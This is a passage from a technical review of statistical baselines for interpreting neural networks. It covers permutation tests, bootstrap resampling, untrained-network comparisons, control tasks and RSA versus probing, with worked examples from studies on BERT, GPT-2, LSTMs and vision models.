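Shuffling assumes that the stimuli are exchangeable, which is false if they come in groups. Suppose a stimulus set has ten short words and ten long words, with ten sentences for each word, and the network's vectors reflect only whether the word is short or long. The researcher tests a meaningless hypothesis that divides the words into two random groups of ten.

The random groups will line up with length to some extent unless each contains exactly five short words, and all ten sentences for each word will repeat the coincidence. Shuffling the 200 sentences freely counts these repeats as independent evidence, so the test gives *p* < 0.01 for 66% of random divisions. A valid test shuffles the 20 words and keeps each word's sentences together, much as Hewitt and Liang drew one random label per word type.

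Gröger and colleagues recommend such *restricted permutations* whenever samples are grouped. Researchers shuffle whole groups if the property is the same throughout each group, and shuffle the stimuli inside each group if it varies there. These restrictions leave fewer possible orders, so a small *p*-value may be impossible in a design with only a few large groups.

A similar problem arises when stimuli have neighbours instead of clear groups. Ecologists often compare two quantities measured at the same places, such as temperature and the frequency of a gene. Nearby places tend to have similar values of both, a pattern called *spatial autocorrelation*. Guillot and Rousset simulated pairs of independent quantities, each spatially autocorrelated, and applied Mantel tests with a nominal error rate of 5%. With 50 sites and the strongest autocorrelation they tried, between 25% and 40% of the tests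 were significant. With 200 sites, the figure reached 55%.

This happens because shuffling breaks up the spatial pattern of one quantity as well as its relation to the other. Two smooth patterns line up by chance much more often than a smooth pattern and a scrambled one, so the shuffled scores vary too little. Adding sites in the same area does not help, because they mostly repeat information from neighbouring sites.

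The usual remedy was a *partial Mantel test*, which controls for the distances between sites with the same formula as partial RSA. Guillot and Rousset found that it worked when each quantity followed a straight-line trend across the map but otherwise left the error rate almost as high. A regression on distance removes only a small part of an irregular spatial pattern, and the remainder is still autocorrelated. In a more realistic case, with the actual elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon and simulated rates of infection with a parasitic worm, the partial test was wrong 27.5% of the time. They recommend statistical models that explicitly include the autocorrelation. The test remains valid if only one of the two quantities is autocorrelated and neither has a trend.

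RSA on the numbers 4 to 20, as in Cacioli's study, has the same problem. Any representation that changes smoothly along the number line will tend to correlate with any hypothesis that also changes smoothly along it, and shuffling the numbers destroys this smoothness. A significant result therefore shows little more than that the representation and the hypothesis both follow numerical order. The comparison between Cacioli's two matrices is more informative because both matrices follow numerical order.

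Words drawn independently from a vocabulary do not have this problem. If part of speech is associated with the network's distances because both are related to word frequency, that association exists in the vocabulary as a whole, and the permutation test correctly detects it. The researcher would be mistaken to attribute the association to part of speech itself rather than to frequency.

### A sign test on overlapping samples

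Lepori and McCoy used a test that does compare two hypotheses. They drew 100 samples of 200 sentences each from a corpus of about 1,860. For BERT's verb vectors, they then applied a *sign test*, which counted how often the subject hypothesis fitted better than the hypothesis for the other noun. If both fitted equally well, each should fit better in about half the samples. The result was *p* < 0.001, which requires one hypothesis to fit better in at least 67 of the 100 samples.

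A sign test assumes that the samples are independent, but these all came from the same corpus, and each sentence appears in about eleven of them. Suppose the two hypotheses fit equally well across all the sentences that the templates could produce. One of them will still fit slightly better in any particular corpus, and that advantage will carry over to most of the samples. If the difference between the scores behaves like an average over sentences, the sign test will give *p* < 0.001 in about a quarter of such corpora. With 10,000 samples from the same corpus instead of 100, it will do so in about 90%.

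The *p*-value therefore applies only to this corpus. Dividing the corpus into separate samples of 200 would avoid the overlap but give only nine samples. Even if the subject hypothesis won all nine, *p* would be 0.004. The sentences also reuse the same nouns, so separate samples would still not be fully independent.

The finding may still be true. The agreement between the two templates and the pronoun experiment is better evidence for it than the *p*-values are.

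### Resampling the stimuli

To generalise beyond the stimuli tested, a researcher has to estimate how much the result would change with a new set. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends a *bootstrap*. The researcher draws *n* times with replacement from the *n* stimuli, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculates the difference between the two hypotheses' scores. The standard deviation of this difference over many repetitions estimates its uncertainty, and a *t*-test compares the observed difference with that estimate.

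The method leaves out pairs made of a stimulus and its own duplicate, for the same reason that RSA leaves out the diagonal. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* avoids duplicates by drawing 90% of the stimuli without replacement. But samples that large are nearly identical, so the spread of a simple average across them is only a third of its true standard error, and the researcher has to multiply it by three.

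*Statistical inference on representational geometries* also measured what happens when researchers ignore the choice of stimuli. It simulated brain data and two models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then tested them on smaller random sets. When tests allowed only for differences between people, the false-positive rate grew with the number of people and reached 60% with 40 people. When tests resampled the stimuli, the rate stayed below the nominal 5%. Adding people has the same effect as adding samples in the sign test, because it makes the estimate more precise for one stimulus set without making that set more representative.

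In further simulations, the bootstrap estimated uncertainty accurately with 40 or more stimuli. With fewer, it overestimated uncertainty, which makes the test too cautious. Nili and colleagues had warned of the opposite error, describing the basic bootstrap as slightly optimistic.

A study of a single trained network has no people to resample, but several copies trained from different random starting weights could play a similar role. Resampling copies and stimuli together would then support conclusions about both. Simply doing both at once counts the variance from noise three times, so *Statistical inference on representational geometries* corrects the estimate:

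variance = 2 × (variance from resampling copies + variance from resampling stimuli) − variance from resampling both

(The exact version includes small adjustments for the number of copies and stimuli.)

The bootstrap supports conclusions only about the population from which the stimuli are a random sample. Resampling Lepori and McCoy's sentences would show whether the result should hold for other sentences built from the same templates and nouns. To extend the conclusion to new nouns, one would have to resample the nouns and keep or drop all of each noun's sentences together.

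## What does an untrained network rule out?

A permutation test can show that a network's distances are related to part of speech, but not that the network learned anything about part of speech. Researchers repeat the analysis on an untrained network, with the same stimuli and labels, to find out whether training matters. If the untrained network scores as high as the trained one, the trained network's score is not evidence of learning.

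Untrained networks often score far above chance. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared trained and untrained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time. They trained classifiers with 1,000 hidden units to predict each word's part of speech and its *supertag*, one of 1,327 labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each network's best layer, with the classifier trained on either all the labelled sentences or 1% of them.

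| Method | Part of speech, all | Part of speech, 1% | Supertags, all | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM (better of two) | 93.8 | 79.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Language model trained on 63 million sentences | 96.9 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

When classifiers were trained on all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM came within about 3 points of the language model on part-of-speech tagging and 8 on supertagging. With 1% of the data, it did worse than a lookup table. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifier was recovering the neighbouring words from the LSTM's state and memorising which tags went with which combinations of words, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word, and the untrained LSTMs beat every trained one. Training had therefore made some information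 harder to recover, so an untrained network can't be treated as simply having less information than a trained one.

The untrained LSTMs also had higher part-of-speech accuracy in their first layer than in their second. Researchers had seen the same pattern in trained translation models, but because it can arise from the architecture alone, it is not by itself evidence of what translation teaches a network.

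### Why do random weights keep so much?

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix with *m* rows of independent random weights, each with mean zero and variance 1/*m*. For two inputs *x* and *y*, each of the *m* outputs differs by an amount whose square averages ‖*x* − *y*‖²/*m*. Adding up the *m* squares gives

average squared distance after the layer = ‖*x* − *y*‖²

With many units, the actual distance is close to this average, so nearby inputs stay close together. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) proves that networks with several nonlinear layers also preserve the structure of their inputs, well enough for someone to reconstruct the inputs from the activations.

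In a language model, the input begins as one vector per word. If these vectors are random, have length 1 and contain hundreds of numbers, any two of them are almost perpendicular. Now add up the vectors in each of two sentences with *n*₁ and *n*₂ different words, *k* of them shared. The sums have a dot product of about *k*, and

squared distance between the sentences ≈ *n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2*k*

"A cat chased my dog" and "a cat chased my horse" share four words of five, so their cosine similarity is about 0.8. Distances between an untrained network's representations already reflect shared words and sentence length, so any hypothesis matrix that correlates with either will tend to score above zero.

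Real architectures add more structure. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) points out that a randomly initialised transformer still has a learned tokenizer (the component that splits text into units), positional information, and attention that excludes later tokens.

The same effect appears in studies that predict brain activity from language models. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) found that untrained models predicted a significant part of the brain's response to language, and that an untrained LSTM did not differ significantly from random word vectors. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi and Hadidi, 2024) found that untrained models explained nothing beyond sentence length and position in the text. Identifying these features is more informative than reporting a high baseline, because researchers can then control for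 them directly.

### Syntax trees for arithmetic

Chrupała and Alishahi ran probes and RSA on both trained and untrained networks. They began with an artificial language of expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), with addition and subtraction modulo 10, so that 3+7 gives 0 and the whole expression gives 8. They trained one LSTM to output the value of an expression, a second to output the depth of its syntax tree, and a third to rewrite the expression with each operator in front of its operands. They used each LSTM's state after the last symbol as the representation.

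For the hypothesis matrix, they needed a measure of how similar two syntax trees are. They used a *tree kernel*, which counts the fragments that two trees share and uses a parameter λ to reduce the weight of large fragments. It first gives each pair of nodes, one from each tree, a number *C*:

- *C* = 0 if the two nodes branch differently or lead to different words
- *C* = λ if both lead directly to the same word
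- *C* = λ × the product of (1 + *C*) over their matching children otherwise

The kernel *K* is the sum of *C* over all pairs of nodes. Dividing *K*(*a*, *b*) by √(*K*(*a*, *a*)*K*(*b*, *b*)) gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

The tree for the noun phrase "the cat" contains six fragments: the determiner *the*, the noun *cat*, and four versions of the whole phrase, with both words filled in, only the first, only the second, or neither. Three of the six also occur in the tree for "the dog". At λ = 1, every fragment counts equally and the similarity is 3/6 = 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the three shared fragments add up to 1.25 and all six fragments of either phrase add up to 2.125, so the similarity rises to 0.59. Lowering λ makes trees that share only small pieces look more alike. The effect is greater for whole sentences, because the number of large fragments multiplies with every branch.

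Chrupała and Alishahi also used RSA-regress, their combination of RSA and probing. They described each expression by its similarities to 200 reference expressions, once according to the network and once according to the tree kernel. They then trained a regression to predict the kernel similarities from the network similarities and scored it by the correlation between predicted and true values on held-out expressions. The table gives the results at λ = 0.5, all as correlations.

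| Encoder | Probe for tree depth | RSA with tree depth | RSA with syntax trees | RSA-regress with syntax trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.80 | 0.23 | −0.33 | 0.63 |
| Trained on value | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Trained on tree depth | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.06 | 0.87 |
| Trained on rewriting | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The probe recovered tree depth better from the untrained encoder than from the one trained on values. Deep expressions are usually long and often end in several closing brackets, and an untrained LSTM's state probably reflects both.

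The RSA score of −0.33 means that the untrained encoder tends to place expressions with similar trees further apart than other pairs. The cause remains unknown. Chrupała and Alishahi attribute the score to most pairs being far apart according to the tree kernel but close together in the untrained encoder. However, a correlation subtracts both averages, so this difference cannot explain the negative score.

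### Should researchers subtract the untrained score?

Training raised the rewriting encoder's score from −0.33 to 0.53. Chrupała and Alishahi therefore consider the difference, 0.86, a better estimate of what training did than the final score alone. They advise against subtracting for probes and RSA-regress, because a regression may find a property in completely different forms in the untrained and trained networks, and subtraction would still cancel one score against the other. For RSA-regress, the rewriting encoder's gain is only 0.33.

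Their other encoders test this advice. The encoder trained on values has an RSA score of only 0.01 with syntax trees, yet subtracting the untrained score gives it a gain of 0.34, more than the 0.27 for the encoder trained on tree depth. Its RSA-regress score fell slightly, and its probe score for tree depth fell by 0.10. Training probably rearranged its distances around the value of the expression, with which its RSA score was 0.62. This would remove the untrained encoder's negative correlation with syntax trees without adding any syntax. An encoder that turned every expression into noise would also gain 0.33.

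Subtracting an untrained network's plain RSA score from a trained network's can also hide what training changed. Suppose an untrained network scores 0.24 with syntax trees because it encodes sentence length and long sentences have similar trees. Training replaces the information about length with information about syntax, and the score is again 0.24. The difference is zero, as it would be if training had changed nothing.

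Partial RSA can distinguish these cases if the untrained network's distances serve as the control matrix. The partial correlation is 0.25 if the trained and untrained distances are uncorrelated, and 0.06 if they correlate at 0.9. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) used the square of this statistic to control for visual similarity when analyzing a model that matches speech to pictures.

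Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) offer an equivalent for probes in *Conditional probing*. A representation might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as *love*, which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe would do worse on this representation than on a baseline of ordinary word vectors, and subtracting the baseline score would give a negative result. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline and the representation together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation. The difference between the two probes' scores measures what the representation adds.

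The conditional probing experiments used context-free word vectors as the baseline, but the activations of an untrained network could be used instead. In ELMo, subtracting the baseline's score left the first recurrent layer with 0.20 bits of information about coarse parts of speech and the second with 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the first layer's lead came from information already in the word vectors beneath it.

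### English sentences and the choice of λ

Chrupała and Alishahi then compared sentence representations with the syntax trees of 2,002 English sentences. They replaced every word in the trees with the same placeholder, so that only structure counted. The representations came from 24-layer BERT and from InferSent, a sentence encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the RSA scores.

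| Network | λ = 0.5, untrained | λ = 0.5, trained | λ = 1, untrained | λ = 1, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| BERT, last layer | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.14 | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.18 |

At λ = 0.5, untrained InferSent scored higher than the last layer of trained BERT. Word counts scored 0.18, although the trees contained no words. Sentences with similar words and lengths tend to share many small tree fragments, and a low λ gives those fragments more weight.

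At λ = 1, the scores for word counts and the untrained InferSent fell to about zero. The trained scores fell as well, but the gap between trained and untrained networks widened in every row, from 0.06 to 0.10 for InferSent and from 0.18 to 0.25 for BERT's best layer. Comparison with the untrained networks suggests that λ = 1 is the better test of learned syntax, although a researcher who looked only at trained networks would probably prefer λ = 0.5 because it gives higher scores. The comparison is inconclusive for RSA-regress, in which untrained networks still scored between 0.48 and 0.52 at λ = 1.

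The untrained baseline also depends on the architecture. Chrupała and colleagues tested whether speech models represent phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. They applied probes and RSA both to single moments of activity and to activity pooled over a whole utterance. Probes on single moments did nearly as well on untrained recurrent models as on trained ones, but training made a clear difference in a transformer. A random recurrent layer mixes each moment with the one before, which keeps local context available, whereas a random transformer layer mixes in every moment of the utterance.

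Both methods clearly separated trained from untrained networks of either kind when applied to pooled activity. Someone who had only probed single moments would have concluded that learning hardly affected how the recurrent models represent sounds. Chrupała and colleagues recommend always running the analysis on an untrained network as well, and using more than one method.

### A hundred random networks

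One untrained network gives a single score, which doesn't show how much scores vary between random initialisations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "responses" because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability methods often produce similarly spurious findings on random networks.

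The test re-initialises the network 100 times and repeats the whole analysis each time. The *p*-value comes from the same formula as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled stimuli, so it cannot fall below 0.0099. The paper applies this test to three linear probes:

| Property | Network | What the test randomises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | The whole model | No layer significantly better than random networks |
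| Part of speech | BERT | The whole model | Only middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia 160M | All weights except the embeddings | Final layers significantly better |

Probes on every BERT layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. Each probe used the average of a text's word vectors. Even when those vectors are random, their average contains information about which words occur, so a probe can learn that *awful* signals a bad review.

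The paper warns that failing this test does not show that information is absent. A part-of-speech probe succeeds in BERT's early layers too, but much of the information it needs is already in the word vectors and remains after a pass through random layers, so the test cannot show that it comes from training. The same applies to sentiment.

In the geographical experiment, the embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, and the paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. The comparison with random layers does not support this conclusion, because layers that passed the embeddings on unchanged would stay at 0.45 and also score above 0.38. To show that the layers add something, the trained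 score has to exceed the score of the embeddings. The paper describes the improvement as slight. It amounts to 25 standard deviations because the random networks differed very little from one another.

### Which weights should be random?

Each way of randomising a network answers a different question:

| What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|
| All weights, including the embeddings | Does the score depend on training at all? |
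| All layers, but not the embeddings | Do the trained layers do better than random ones given the same word vectors? |
| One block of layers | Does the score depend on what that block learned? |
| Amount of training (a partly trained checkpoint) | When during training did the score change? |

A fully randomised network is the easiest baseline for a trained network to beat, because the trained embeddings alone may be enough. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the other layers is usually stricter, but the random layers can damage information the embeddings contained, as in the geographical experiment. The embeddings' own score is therefore worth reporting too.

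*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the representations. This cannot work as a baseline for linear probes or for RSA with Euclidean or cosine distance, because rotation does not change their scores. It makes sense only for methods that depend on individual units, such as RSA with Spearman distance.

A single random network can also be unusual. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained transformers and found that the representations of unrelated inputs clustered around a direction set by the random seed. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one seed made the same token the top prediction for 10.2% of inputs, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Another seed favoured a different token. The preference was far weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, where no token was the top prediction for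 more than 0.09% of inputs.

The crowding makes all cosine distances small, which does not in itself affect RSA. But the remaining differences may depend on the seed, so researchers should average over several seeds. Li and colleagues also found that the bias survives training, so a trained network resembles its own initialization in ways that it does not resemble other random networks. Words that are rare in the training data can also keep traces of their initial vectors.

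### When untrained networks seem to win

Untrained vision networks can also resemble one another. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined randomly initialised versions of 79 architectures and found that they shared far more structure than expected by chance, although this structure differed strongly from what trained networks share. Similarity between two networks is therefore not enough to show that they learned the same thing.

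A more surprising claim is that untrained networks sometimes match the brain better than trained ones. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) reported this for V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, using RSA on brain scans of three people who had seen 720 images. A later paper, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026), traces the result to how the analysis normalised the scans.

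The problem arises with correlation distance when each voxel has its own average level of response. Suppose three voxels respond to two images with (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1). The patterns are opposites, so their correlation distance is 2, the maximum. Adding the same baseline of (10, 0, −10) to both gives (11, −2, −9) and (9, 2, −11), and the distance shrinks to 0.06. With such a baseline left in, the distances mostly reflect how strongly each image drives the shared pattern. The same can happen in a network whose units have different average activations.

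The table gives the untrained network's RSA score minus the trained network's. The second data set comes from a different laboratory's scans of eight people viewing natural scenes.

| Treatment of the scans | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Normalised over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Normalised within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

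The original analysis normalised each voxel over the whole experiment, but all 720 images came from a single session, so that session's average pattern remained in the data. Before loading the unnormalised scans from the second data set, Leutenegger predicted that the untrained network would also score higher than the trained one on them, and it did in all eight people. The untrained network's distances followed overall response strength more closely than the trained network's did. Removing overall response strength from the network and brain distances changed the difference between the two networks from +0.116 to −0.009.

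A ridge regression from network activations to voxels favoured the trained network in both data sets. The regression fits a constant for each voxel, which absorbs the baseline. Here, the regression was less sensitive to an arbitrary choice than RSA was. But the baseline does not fully explain the untrained network's lead under RSA, because that network also led by 0.023 in the first data set with Euclidean distance, which a shared baseline cannot affect.

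These results also cast doubt on some comparisons with partly trained networks. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) measured RSA scores at eight points, from no training to 40 passes through the training images. It used 720 images from the same collection of scans and calculated correlation distance without centring the network's units, so a high score before training could have the same cause. It also chose the best layer separately at each point, so a change in score may partly reflect a change in which layer was chosen.

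Researchers must also choose what counts as "untrained". Many vision networks contain *batch normalisation*, which rescales each unit using a stored mean and variance. A researcher can leave these at their default values or estimate them by running images through the network without changing its weights. In one of Leutenegger's participants, the RSA scores of these two untrained versions differed by 0.047, while those of the default version and the trained network differed by 0.028. Under ridge regression, the scores of the two untrained versions differed by only 0.002.

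Leutenegger also tried a baseline with no network, using only a map of each image's brightness and a map of its local contrast. Under ridge regression, these two maps predicted V1 better than every network, trained or untrained, in both data sets.

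## Do the three baselines answer the same question?

Control tasks, permutation tests and untrained networks each randomise a different part of the analysis, so each tests a different explanation for a high score.

| | Control task | Permutation test | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher randomises | The label of each word type | Which stimulus goes with which label or row | The network's weights |
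| What stays the same | The network, the inputs and the kind of probe | The network, the stimuli and the size of each class | The stimuli, the labels and the architecture |
| A good result | High selectivity | A small *p*-value | A much lower score than the trained network's |
| What a good result rules out | The probe learns any labels for these words equally well | The stimuli and labels matched by luck | The architecture and the inputs produce the whole score |
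| What it leaves possible | The labels follow word frequency, or an untrained network would do as well | The same two possibilities | Training only made words easier to identify, so the probe could memorise their labels |

A control task and a permutation test both train a probe on random labels, but only in a control task does an input keep the same random label when it recurs in the held-out data. *To See or To Please* (2026) gave random labels to 1,000 hidden states from each of three vision-language models and trained a probe to predict the labels. Its average accuracy on held-out states was between 0.478 and 0.486, about the same as guessing, while the same kind of probe distinguished real images from noise with an accuracy of at least 0.99. The probe's success with real images and noise is therefore not explained by an ability to separate any two sets of inputs. But each state had its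 own random label, so unlike a control task, this test does not measure how much the probe can memorise.

A permutation test also can't replace an untrained-network baseline. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shuffled diagnoses among participants and found that two probes on a pretrained model of brain recordings depended on the real diagnoses. According to the protocol, this doesn't show whether the pretrained model is better than a randomly initialised one.

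Beating an untrained network doesn't show what a model learned from training, either. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) measured how much better probes recognised names in pretrained models than in re-initialised copies. For Luganda, the gain was larger in two models that had never trained on the language than in one that had. The study attributes this to related Bantu languages in the training data.

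### Does selectivity have an RSA counterpart?

The most direct way to apply selectivity to RSA would be to shuffle the hypothesis matrix, recalculate the RSA score, and subtract the result from the real score. If every word occurs only once, the shuffled correlation averages zero, so subtracting that average changes nothing. Hewitt and Liang's probes, by contrast, learned 71% to 93% of their random part-of-speech tags.

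Some similarity measures do not average zero after shuffling. When *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared networks on mismatched inputs, three of eight measures returned to zero and five did not. Subtracting the shuffled score would change the scores for those five, but it would correct for chance, not for anything a classifier had learned.

Repeated words create a closer parallel to the control task. Suppose a stimulus set contains 100 words in ten sentences each, and the network represents only which word it is reading. Two occurrences of the same word are at distance 0, and all other pairs are at distance 1. Now divide the words at random into ten groups of ten and build a 0/1 hypothesis matrix. The RSA score is

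√(*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*))) ≈ 0.29

where *p* is the share of pairs that contain the same word twice (0.9%) and *q* is the share that fall in the same group (9.9%). A probe could learn these random groups perfectly. Real word classes of the same size would also score 0.29, so subtracting the random score would correctly leave zero. Using each word once avoids the problem for RSA, but a probe trained on ordinary text has no such simple remedy.

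Papadimitriou and Prince's random grouping, which has the same class sizes and maximum score as their verb classes, is another candidate. But if each verb belongs to only one class, this grouping is just one shuffle of the hypothesis matrix. A permutation test repeats the same comparison with thousands of shuffles, so it also shows how much the scores vary. Neither method can show whether the real classes score well because their members are equally common.

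A rival hypothesis keeps the network, the stimuli, the distance measure and the form of the matrix, and changes only the property. Lepori and McCoy compared a hypothesis with its rival for the nouns in a sentence. Like selectivity, this comparison subtracts a score that the analysis can reach without the property of interest.

But the result depends on which rival the researcher chooses. In Lepori and McCoy's sentences with prepositional phrases, the subject's lead was 0.046 over the other noun and 0.084 over a random noun not in the sentence, so a weaker rival made the hypothesis look better. Control tasks also involve choices, such as how many labels to use, but a researcher can run one without first thinking of the right alternative property.

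Baselines can also set the scale for an RSA score. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) compared speech models with a hypothesis matrix of acoustic distances between vowels, calculated from the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. The table gives the median RSA scores across fifteen languages.

| Representation | RSA score |
|---|---|
| The acoustic measurements themselves | 1.00 |
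| Pretrained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Spectral features, with no learning | 0.85 |
| Untrained networks | 0.50 |
| A model trained on images | 0.33 |

Khaous and Wisniewski use a scale on which the untrained networks are at 0% and a perfect score is 100%. The pretrained models are at 80% and the spectral features at 71%. The spectral features show that most of the vowel structure is already easy to compute from the sound, and that random layers obscure it. Comparing the pretrained models only with untrained networks would miss this and make training seem to matter a great deal.

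### Control tasks on an untrained network

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a network cannot encode random labels, so accuracy on them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by running a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 with both trained and random weights. If only the probe mattered, its accuracy on the control task should have been the same for both.

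They used a linear classifier on the last layer, a two-layer neural network on a weighted mixture of GPT-2's layers, and prompting, which has no separate classifier. Prompting adds the word in question to the end of the sentence and trains 200 vectors at the start of the input so that GPT-2, whose own weights stay fixed, produces the right tag. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Method | GPT-2 | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
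|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Trained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Two-layer classifier | Trained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Prompting | Trained | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Linear classifier | Untrained | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| Two-layer classifier | Untrained | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Prompting | Untrained | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |

All three methods learned far fewer random tags from the untrained network. Training cannot have taught GPT-2 those tags, but it evidently made the words easier to tell apart, and a probe must tell words apart to memorise their tags. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

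Selectivity can still serve its original purpose of choosing between probes for one representation, but using it to compare networks is riskier. For the two-layer classifier, training GPT-2 raised accuracy by 46 points on the real tags and 24 on the random ones, so selectivity rose by only 22. An increase in accuracy over an untrained network is therefore not a pure measure of learned grammar. These results don't prove that half the improvement on real tags came from memorising, though, because the classifier may use different information for the two tasks.

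Training may not always raise control accuracy. Zhang and Bowman found that neighbouring words were easier to identify from their untrained LSTMs than from their trained ones. The low control scores for untrained GPT-2 may partly reflect the short training of the probes, which saw the data only once. Training the probes for longer might have let them memorise more tags from the same vectors.

The two baselines give conflicting results for prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, but its accuracy on real tags falls the most, by 81 points, when GPT-2 is untrained. Li and colleagues prefer the second comparison and conclude that prompting learns little on its own. The 74% accuracy on random tags is strong evidence against that conclusion, because prompting can evidently memorise arbitrary labels when GPT-2 is trained. Prompting acts through GPT-2's own layers, so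 randomising them disables the method as well as removing what GPT-2 learned. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that noise in the random network prevents the prompt from learning the task.

The original reading of selectivity remains common. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) report 96% accuracy on part of speech and 63% on a control task, and use the resulting selectivity of 33 to check that their probe is not too expressive. But they trained on the control task for only as many steps as the real task had needed. The 63% therefore depends on the length of training and how easily RoBERTa's vectors identify words, as well as on the probe's expressivity.

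### Colour terms under both methods

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) used a linear probe and RSA to compare language models' vectors for colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look to people.

For RSA, they used the 18 most common colour terms, which make 153 pairs. For the probe, they used 330 colour chips and trained a regression to predict each chip's three CIELAB coordinates. For the control task, they shuffled the coordinates among the chips, and they defined selectivity as the resulting drop in the share of variance explained. The table gives the best layer's score for the BERT models.

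| Representation | RSA score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Word co-occurrence counts (two-word window) | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| fastText word vectors | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT-mini | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| BERT-base | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| BERT-large | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| BERT-large, colour terms without a sentence | 0.16 | 0.75 |

Both methods give larger BERT models higher scores, but the RSA score triples from the smallest model to the largest while selectivity rises by only 0.03. The methods differ most when BERT-large receives a colour term with no sentence around it. Averaged over layers, the RSA score is then 0.01 and selectivity is 0.73.

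The way Abdou and colleagues built the chips' vectors probably explains much of this difference. For each chip, they averaged the vectors of the names 51 people gave it, weighted by how many people used each name. If 40 people called a chip *blue* and 11 called it *purple*, its vector would be 40/51 of the vector for *blue* plus 11/51 of the vector for *purple*. A linear probe then only has to assign a colour to each of the 18 terms. If the training chips cover all the terms, a regression without a penalty makes exactly the same predictions from any 18 linearly independent vectors, whether they are random or come from BERT.

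The colour structure can therefore come from the human naming data, with no contribution from the language model beyond distinguishing the terms. Swapping the chips' coordinates cannot reveal this, because it also breaks the link between names and colours. In the actual experiment, a penalty on the regression's weights gave the vectors some influence, but selectivity still varied little. Abdou and colleagues conclude that the probe's success reflects information in the representations rather than memorisation. The control task supports only the claim that the probe did not memorise. Random vectors or an untrained network would be a better test of whether its success reflects information in the representations. RSA avoids the problem here because it compares the terms' vectors directly.

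### Other comparisons of probes and RSA

*Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language* (Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues, 2021) analyses speech models that turn sound into sequences of codes. For a model trained to match speech with pictures, RSA separated trained from untrained versions more clearly than a phoneme probe did. Higy and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant information, such as the speaker's identity, which lowers an RSA score but need not affect a probe.

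They found some support for this with a separate classifier, which showed that codes from the model's first recurrent layer retained the most information about the speaker. But their probe predicted phonemes at single moments, while RSA compared whole utterances. The length of speech also mattered for Chrupała and colleagues, whose RSA scores at single moments were low for trained and untrained networks alike. The wider gap under RSA may therefore come partly from this difference in length.

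In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), a probe and a similarity comparison seem to disagree at first. The probe predicted whether two countries share a border, with a selectivity between 0.30 and 0.37. Its control task permuted the answers and gave about 50% accuracy, so selectivity was accuracy above chance. The similarity comparison measured how much more alike two cities' vectors were when the cities were in the same country. The difference in cosine similarity was 0.27 for word2vec but only 0.01 for GPT-2.

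Yet both methods ranked the six models in nearly the same order. GPT-2's average similarities were 0.90 within countries and 0.89 between them. This difference of 0.01 is also hard to interpret, because it could be large if individual similarities vary little around these averages. An RSA score would take that variation into account.

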